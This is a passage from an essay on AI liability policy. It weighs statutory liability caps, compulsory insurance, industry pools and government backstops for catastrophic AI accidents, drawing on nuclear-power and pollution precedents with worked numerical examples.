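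A cap would not solve the problem that liability can discourage developers from studying flaws. Suppose a developer can study a flaw that might cause a $50 billion accident. The study would reduce the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.6%, but its findings would raise the chance of losing a lawsuit afterwards from 50% to 90%. The developer's expected damages would rise from $250 million to $270 million, so it would rather not do the study, even though the study would prevent $200 million of expected harm. With a $10 billion cap, its expected damages would still rise, from $50 million to $54 million. The cap reduces the extra damages the developer expects from the evidence, but it reduces the savings from making the accident less likely by the same proportion.

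A cap with an exception for recklessness could make matters worse. If a developer owed at most $10 billion for carelessness but the full $50 billion for recklessness, evidence that its managers ignored an internal warning could add $40 billion to its liability. Managers would have a strong reason to respond to warnings, but also a reason to discourage employees from writing them down. Without the exception, though, the cap would protect developers that knowingly ignored serious dangers, so legislators could hardly omit it.

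A cap might help with another problem that Ramakrishnan raises. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. If it has $100 billion and owes $150 billion, it might rush out a new model. A $50 billion cap would leave it with $50 billion to protect. But the cap would also have weakened its reason to prevent the first accident.

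Ramakrishnan suggests several changes to liability law that address the problem more directly. Legislators could impose extra damages on developers that harmed people if they failed to investigate or disclose what happened, or had not hired independent evaluators. They could also make executives and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired such evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and to let independent people check that they do.

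Protected reporting could help too, but unlike the November guidance, it would have to cover lawsuits as well as agency penalties. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using a promptly filed safety report as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. This would make some victims' cases harder to win, but the public might learn of dangers in time to prevent other accidents.

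Some legislators might prefer to offer protection from liability in exchange for disclosure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, warn that a safe harbour for meeting light requirements such as transparency would greatly reduce developers' incentive to do anything the law did not expressly require. A high cap would weaken that incentive less, because developers would still pay for smaller accidents. Legislators who already know what they want developers to disclose can require it without limiting liability.

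### The race and reputation

Developers would still race to release models before their rivals if liability were capped. Plaintiffs in several suits allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Any developer that delays a release can lose customers to a rival, and liability is one of the few financial reasons to accept that loss.

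Suppose another week of testing would cost a developer $300 million in lost business and reduce the chance of a $200 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. If the developer were liable for all the damage, the testing would save it $400 million in expected damages, so it would have a financial reason to wait. With a $20 billion cap, the testing would save it only $40 million, so it would do better financially to release the model immediately.

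Reputation would still give developers a reason to be careful. Customers may leave a developer whose model has caused a disaster, and skilled employees may not want to work there. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more than the damages do. A cap preserves much of this effect because victims can still sue and uncover internal documents, whereas immunity would remove most of their reason to sue.

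But reputation protects the public only if people find out what a company did. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use DuPont's six decades of emitting the toxic chemical PFOA to explain how lawsuits, regulation and reputation can all fail at once, letting a company profit from serious harm. An AI developer could similarly keep its reputation if nobody could trace an attack to its model.

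Reactor owners have another reason to be careful, because a serious accident would probably destroy their own plant. Heyes noted in *Regulation* that this loss and the damage to the owner's reputation could be enormous even with a cap, although still far below the $100 billion of harm that the worst accident might cause. An AI developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid might lose customers, but it would still have its data centres. A cap could therefore reduce care more in AI than it does in nuclear power.

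### Evidence from nuclear power and industrial pollution

After 45 years of the Price-Anderson Act, Heyes found "little or no hard empirical" evidence on whether it had made reactors less safe. Horst likewise found few academic papers on how the protection affected operators' behaviour. The effect is hard to study because Congress capped the industry's liability from the start, so there is no uncapped period of American nuclear power for comparison. Severe accidents are also rare, and federal regulators require many precautions that liability might otherwise encourage.

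Heyes describes indirect evidence from a 1990s court case in which the city of Toronto and others challenged Canada's cap on nuclear liability. Ralph Winter, a professor testifying about the cap, said an internal memo from Ontario Hydro showed that the utility had discretion over safety even under regulation, knew what extra safety would cost, and looked for cheaper alternatives. This suggests that a cap could affect how careful a utility is, but not that Canada's cap did.

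The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* gives another example. A reactor owner that spent $15 million on a filter for its containment building's vents would save nothing on its liability insurance. The average premium was only $830,000 a year, so even if the filter had eliminated it, the filter would have taken 18 years to pay for itself. The organisation campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, and the example concerns one device, but the example shows that a small insurance bill can give an owner little reason to take an expensive precaution.

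The best evidence comes from industrial pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling increased protection for the parents of some subsidiaries but not others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the change in pollution at the affected subsidiaries' plants with the change at other plants over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed pollution equally at both groups of plants.

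Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The evidence suggests that these plants spent less on controlling pollution, not that they produced more. Sussman (2019) reports in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides on the study, that measures to reduce pollution during production fell by 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel (2019) reported in an earlier summary of their work that the effect was concentrated among plants whose parents were close to financial distress. These parents probably cared more about immediate cash needs than about bills that might arrive years later.

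These percentages are not estimates of how much a cap would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. Factories release pollution routinely, so their owners can expect some cleanup costs, but AI managers might pay little attention to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ruinous judgment even without a cap. The Supreme Court also shielded parent companies from their subsidiaries' cleanup bills, whereas a cap would leave a developer liable up to a fixed amount, so a high cap should have a smaller effect than that ruling did.

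Still, the study gives some reason to doubt Trout's view that liability above a high cap mainly affects how much companies do rather than how carefully they do it.

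## Could a cap make catastrophic AI losses insurable?

One argument for a liability cap concerns victims rather than investors. A developer that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for it, so victims would be better off if an insurer had agreed beforehand to pay. If insurers will agree only when they know the most they could owe, a cap might get some victims more money than they would receive without one.

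### Trout's proposal

Trout models such a proposal on nuclear power. It would create special rules for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Ordinary law would still govern everything else, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice.

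The words "easily could have" extend the definition to near misses. If an AI agent took control of a regional power grid and an engineer cut it off after an hour, local businesses could claim under the special rules even if the outage cost them only $30 million. Lawyers would probably fight over this definition, and the side they took would depend on the size of the loss. Plaintiffs with losses below the cap would want the special rules because they make it easier to win, while a developer facing losses far above the cap would want them because they limit what it owes.

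Under these rules the developer would be strictly liable. It would keep only a few defences, such as showing that the victims wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit their own losses.

Liability would also be exclusive, or "channeled", meaning victims could sue the developer but not the hospital that used its model or the cloud company that ran it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that channeling typically determines only whom victims may sue. The developer could still try to recover money from a careless customer afterwards.

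Every developer covered by the rules would have to buy insurance, for three reasons. First, a company that would go bankrupt before paying for the harm it caused has too little reason to be careful. Second, the most successful developer may be the one that most underestimates the danger, because it moves faster than competitors that see the risk more clearly. Economists call this the winner's curse. An overconfident manager can ignore a possible lawsuit in 2035 but still has to pay this year's premium. Third, the requirement stops the safest developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with the riskiest ones.

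Finally, Trout would cap developers' liability well above what they could pay. Trout thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that the public benefits of frontier AI justify keeping them affordable.

### What victims would gain and give up

The table shows what victims would collect on average, leaving insurance aside, from a developer that can pay $100 billion, if they had a 50% chance of proving negligence under present law and always won under strict liability.

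| Harm | Negligence, no cap | Strict liability, $20 billion cap | Strict liability, $50 billion cap | Strict liability, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 billion | $25 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |

With the $20 billion cap, victims gain from the exchange if the harm is below $40 billion and lose if it is above. With the $50 billion cap, they never do worse on average than they do now. To guarantee that, the cap must be at least the chance of proving negligence multiplied by what the developer could pay. If victims could prove negligence 90% of the time, the cap would have to be at least $90 billion.

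Victims would also give up their claims against everyone except the developer. If a hospital ignored obvious warnings about a model, its patients could no longer collect from the hospital or its insurer, even after the developer had paid the full amount under its cap.

In the table, all of the gain comes from strict liability, and the cap only reduces what victims collect. Compulsory insurance could add a further gain, especially when the developer has little money. If a start-up with $1 billion caused $10 billion of harm, its victims would now collect $500 million on average. With strict liability and $20 billion of compulsory insurance, they would collect the full $10 billion. The cap helps victims only if insurers would refuse to sell that insurance without it.

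### Policy limits and liability caps

An insurer needs to know the most it could lose to work out how much capital to hold and how much to charge for putting that capital at risk.

Every insurance policy already limits what the insurer pays. If a court awards damages *D* and the policy has a limit *L*, the insurer pays the smaller of *D* and *L*. If a statute also caps the developer's liability at *C*, the insurer pays the smallest of *D*, *L* and *C*. When *C* is at or above *L*, the cap doesn't change the payout, so the insurer needs the same capital and can charge the same premium.

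*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reflects this in its list of what makes a risk insurable, which includes limits on cover as part of keeping the largest possible loss bounded. In car insurance, for example, drivers must usually buy a minimum amount of cover but remain liable for damage above it, and insurers sell millions of these policies.

Trout claims that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. This is true if the law requires developers to insure everything they might owe, because nobody can insure an unlimited sum. But the law could instead require a fixed amount of insurance, such as $2 billion or $20 billion, without capping liability.

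Insurers in Japan and Germany sold limited policies to nuclear reactor operators even though the operators' liability had no limit. Japan makes operators strictly and exclusively liable and requires them to have ¥120 billion of financial cover per site. Germany required up to €2.5 billion of cover. Insurers supplied about a tenth of that, and the operators guaranteed the rest for one another.

A statutory cap could still help insurers, for example by protecting them from judgments above the policy limit. In many American states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle a claim within that limit can owe the whole judgment. If a jury awarded $60 billion against a developer with a $2 billion policy, the insurer might have to litigate whether it owed the other $58 billion. A cap equal to the policy limit would remove that risk, but legislators could also remove it by shielding only the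 insurer from the excess and leaving the developer liable.

Punitive damages are also hard for insurers to predict. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions limiting or barring them as a way to make liability more insurable, though this would conflict with Weil's plan to use them against uninsurable risks. Unlike a cap on total liability, a bar on punitive damages would leave victims' compensatory damages intact.

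Insurers also worry about paying on many policies after one accident. An insurer might have sold $500 million of cover to a developer, $500 million to its cloud supplier and $50 million to each of 20 hospitals that use its model. If victims can sue all of them, the insurer could owe $2 billion. If the law channels liability to the developer, so that victims can sue only the developer, the insurer owes at most $500 million, whether or not liability is capped.

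A cap could make the developer easier to insure but potential victims, such as factories and hospitals, harder to insure, because it limits what the victims' own insurers can recover from the developer. Suppose a computer worm does $50 billion of damage, and these insurers pay $15 billion of it. Without a cap, they would recover the full $15 billion if the developer could pay all claims. With a $20 billion cap shared in proportion to the size of each claim, they would recover only $6 billion.

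Investors outside the insurance industry can also limit their losses by contract. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a trust, collect a high yearly payment from a developer, and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. They couldn't lose more than they put in, whatever the developer owed.

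The article assumes that bond investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount, for a total of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, that would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. This is at most 5% of a $10 billion loss, although according to the article the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Price and investors' doubts about a risk they can't measure limit the bond market, and a liability cap far above $500 million wouldn't address either.

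### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can make a company careless because the insurer pays for its accidents (moral hazard). It can also make a company more careful if the insurer inspects it, charges more for dangerous practices or refuses to cover it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout compares many kinds of insurance to find out which effect is stronger.

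| Type of cover | What insurers or officials did | Apparent effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability | employed engineers, inspected plants and adjusted premiums to the results | probably positive |
| Cars | funded crash tests, lobbied for airbags and monitored some drivers | positive; in one study, drivers who accepted monitoring became 30% safer |
| Large spills and leaks | concentrated on a few very costly risks | positive |
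| Small, routine pollution | gave each customer less attention | weak, and sometimes negative |
| Cyberattacks | mostly sold small policies, and sometimes hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret | mixed |
| US oil spill fund | charged oil companies a flat tax per barrel | none expected |

The study concludes that insurers improve safety most when they cover a few large companies against rare and very expensive accidents. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers work better than general ones, and mutuals seem to work best because their customers own them and so benefit directly from fewer accidents. Limited competition also helps, because competitors can copy the results of an insurer's safety research.

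Clear and strict liability matters too. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customer win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. A single insurer covering a whole industry might discourage better safety practices, because courts judge a company's care partly by what the rest of the industry does. Weil and Arnold argue that unless developers are liable for their accidents, insurance probably won't make them bear the cost.

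Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot for frontier AI safety but won't without a carefully designed mandate. A law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives.

The study's preferred law would cover only a few leading developers and only certain catastrophes, but would require $2 billion or more of insurance. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use their own captive insurers, and only insurers with high financial ratings would qualify.

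Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of this cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford at its 2026 revenue. A start-up with $50 million in sales could not, so Trout suggests that the required amount of cover could depend on how much a developer does.

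The larger problem is that insurers might refuse to sell much more than $500 million of coverage at any price. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers cover them jointly if they didn't. Joint coverage would probably cost developers more, which gives them a reason to form the mutual.

None of this requires a liability cap. According to the study, a cap would reduce premiums, possibly making AI less safe, but a cap above $2 billion would barely change the price of a $2 billion policy. The mandate, the ban on captives and the threat of joint cover would produce nearly all of the proposal's effect.

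It is hard to say how much safety would improve, because the study compares industries qualitatively and does not estimate the number of accidents prevented. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

Nuclear power may be a misleading precedent. An insurer's engineer can inspect a reactor's pumps and compare them with those at other plants, but AI developers hold much of the equivalent knowledge about frontier models. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell which AI developers are riskier. Trout replies that insurers could still require particular safeguards and charge more to developers that operate on a larger scale. But charging by scale mainly gives developers a reason to do less, and only the required safeguards would make what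 they do safer.

A government could help by giving insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computers, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests. But the 2025 study finds that insurers have particular trouble reducing losses from crime, because criminals change their methods. Many feared AI catastrophes involve criminals or terrorists.

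The size of the premium alone probably wouldn't change developers' behavior much. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. A $200 million premium seems even less likely to influence them. An insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, which would stop a developer from operating legally if insurance were mandatory. But a government that wanted the developer's products might not let that happen.

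Softer pressure has sometimes worked. American reactor owners belong to a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects their plants. It once got a utility's top executives removed by showing the company's board and the federal regulator the warnings that the utility had ignored. However, most utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by letting other utilities see how they worked, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and could lose more by doing so.

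Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers would judge developers more honestly than auditors whom the developers choose, because insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. That is an advantage, but only for losses up to the policy limit. An insurer that has issued a $2 billion policy loses the same amount whether an accident costs $3 billion or $500 billion, so it gains nothing from a precaution that only makes the largest accidents smaller.

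An insurer that covers a developer's liability up to $2 billion has no reason to require a precaution that would only reduce losses above that amount. The developer still has a reason to take the precaution if it remains liable for those losses, but not if the law caps its liability at the amount of insurance. Removing this incentive is the most serious problem with using a cap to support insurance.

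### Finding the money without a cap

Several designs would provide more money for victims while keeping the responsible developer liable for all the harm. In the table, five developers can each pay $100 billion, and one of them causes the accident. The first four designs include a compulsory $2 billion insurance policy. The last row shows a fully insured $20 billion cap.

| Design | Who pays for a $10 billion loss | Who pays for a $500 billion loss | Main weakness |
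|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance, unlimited liability above it | insurer $2 billion, developer $8 billion | insurer $2 billion, developer $100 billion, victims $398 billion | high premiums for little cover |
| Industry pool of up to $10 billion per developer | insurer $2 billion, developer $1.6 billion, rivals $6.4 billion | insurer $2 billion, developer $100 billion, rivals $40 billion, victims $358 billion | careful companies pay for accidents the responsible one could afford |
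| Shared residual liability | insurer $2 billion, developer $8 billion | insurer $2 billion, developer $100 billion, rivals $398 billion | one accident could ruin the industry |
| Government backstop with fees | insurer $2 billion, developer $8 billion | insurer $2 billion, developer $100 billion, taxpayers $398 billion | fees may be far too low |
| Fully insured $20 billion cap | insurers $10 billion | insurers $20 billion, victims $480 billion | the developer keeps $100 billion |

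For the $10 billion loss, victims collect everything under all five designs. For the $500 billion loss, they collect the least under the cap, even though it comes with ten times as much insurance. The result would be different for a start-up with little money, because its victims would gain a lot from the extra insurance.

**Compulsory insurance** is the simplest design and probably the easiest to add to present law. Its main benefit for victims is that some money would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. But $2 billion would cover only a fifth of the smaller loss, and at the prices insurers quoted, a developer would pay the whole policy limit in premiums every 10 to 17 years. A wealthy developer might reasonably prefer to keep that amount in a protected account, although it would then lose any safety benefit from the insurer's inspections.

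**An industry pool** funded after an accident would resemble the one for nuclear power. It could pay victims quickly and give developers a reason to monitor one another. But the nuclear industry can divide the bill among about 95 reactors, while five AI developers would each owe a fifth. Rivals would also contribute $6.4 billion toward an accident that the responsible developer could have covered alone, which weakens that developer's reason to be careful. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring the responsible developer to repay the pool, or by letting the pool pay only after that developer's own money ran out.

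**Shared residual liability** takes the latter approach. Friedman models it on the state associations that make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

Friedman also considers asking rivals to pay before a developer goes bankrupt, because bankruptcy might stop it from completing valuable safety work or send its staff and technology to a more reckless company. The rivals' money could then be a loan. Early payment might protect the public from a disorderly collapse, but it would also give developers an argument for rescue whenever they were in trouble.

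In the $500 billion example, the four rivals would keep only $2 billion of their combined $400 billion. They would have a strong reason to prevent such an accident, but limited power to do so. Friedman suggests they could agree on safety practices, share tools and hire outside auditors, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. A rival might still refuse to reveal its research, and a foreign developer might refuse to join.

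Dividing the bill fairly among developers would also be difficult, because Friedman's measures of riskiness, such as computing power and AI revenue, mostly reflect a company's size. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, so the formula would do little to reward care unless it also included safety tests. The scheme also depends, as Friedman acknowledges, on courts holding developers liable.

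**A government backstop** could avoid ruining the rivals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The loss of cover grounded aircraft and halted construction projects whose lenders required insurance. A federal programme brought insurers back by sharing their losses, which limited what they might have to pay but not what victims could claim. However, the report calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it caused moral hazard.

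Charging for the backstop should help, but the price has to depend on how dangerous the developer is. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners paid the federal government for their indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce the fee by running its plant more safely.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes basing the fees on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a certain disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. On average, respondents predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Each yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and each no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

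The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high should expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, so they should do best by answering honestly. Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout would therefore consider ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and would make sure that most respondents were independent.

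But honest experts can still misjudge the risk. In the $500 billion example, taxpayers would owe $398 billion. If experts put the chance of that accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, a fair fee would be about $40 million. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, a fair fee would be about $400 million, and taxpayers would be subsidising the developer by roughly $360 million a year. Trout would also spend the fees on AI safety research and similar programmes, which might prevent the accident but would leave none of that money to cover the losses if it happened.

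Tran objects that state-backed compensation could make the public pay for losses while companies keep the profits, but finds a stronger case for it when the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Such compensation is therefore easier to defend for an AI system that the army commissioned than for a commercial chatbot.

### When a cap would be a fair exchange

A fair exchange would leave victims at least as well off as they are now, in both large and small accidents. That requires strict liability, guaranteed funds to pay claims, and a cap no lower than what victims could expect to collect without the exchange. The cap should not apply if the developer was reckless or let its insurance lapse, or if the policy excludes the accident. It should also rise over time and expire unless legislators renew it.

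Trout's package could meet this test for a start-up with $1 billion. With $20 billion of insurance and a $20 billion cap, its victims would collect more than they do now after an accident of any size. But the same law could leave victims worse off after a $100 billion accident caused by a company that could pay $500 billion. If they have a 50% chance of proving negligence, they can now expect $50 billion on average, but they would get $20 billion under the new law.

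A cap would simply transfer money from victims to the developer if the law gave victims nothing in return. If a $20 billion cap were added to current negligence law without compulsory insurance, the same victims could expect only $10 billion. No insurer would be committed to paying them, and they would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

Even when exchanging a cap for insurance leaves victims better off, legislators should check whether they need to offer the cap to get the insurance. They could ask insurers to quote for the same policy with and without a cap. If $2 billion of cover cost $150 million a year with a cap and $155 million without one, the cap would save the developer $5 million a year but could cost victims tens of billions after an accident. If insurers offered $20 billion of cover with a cap and none without it, the case for a cap would be much stronger, at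 least for developers that could not pay that much themselves.

Developers might also refuse to support strict liability and compulsory insurance unless they got a cap in return. Congress faced a similar choice in 1957, when power companies could credibly threaten to keep building coal plants. AI developers have no comparable alternative business, so legislators have less reason to offer them a low cap in exchange for their support.
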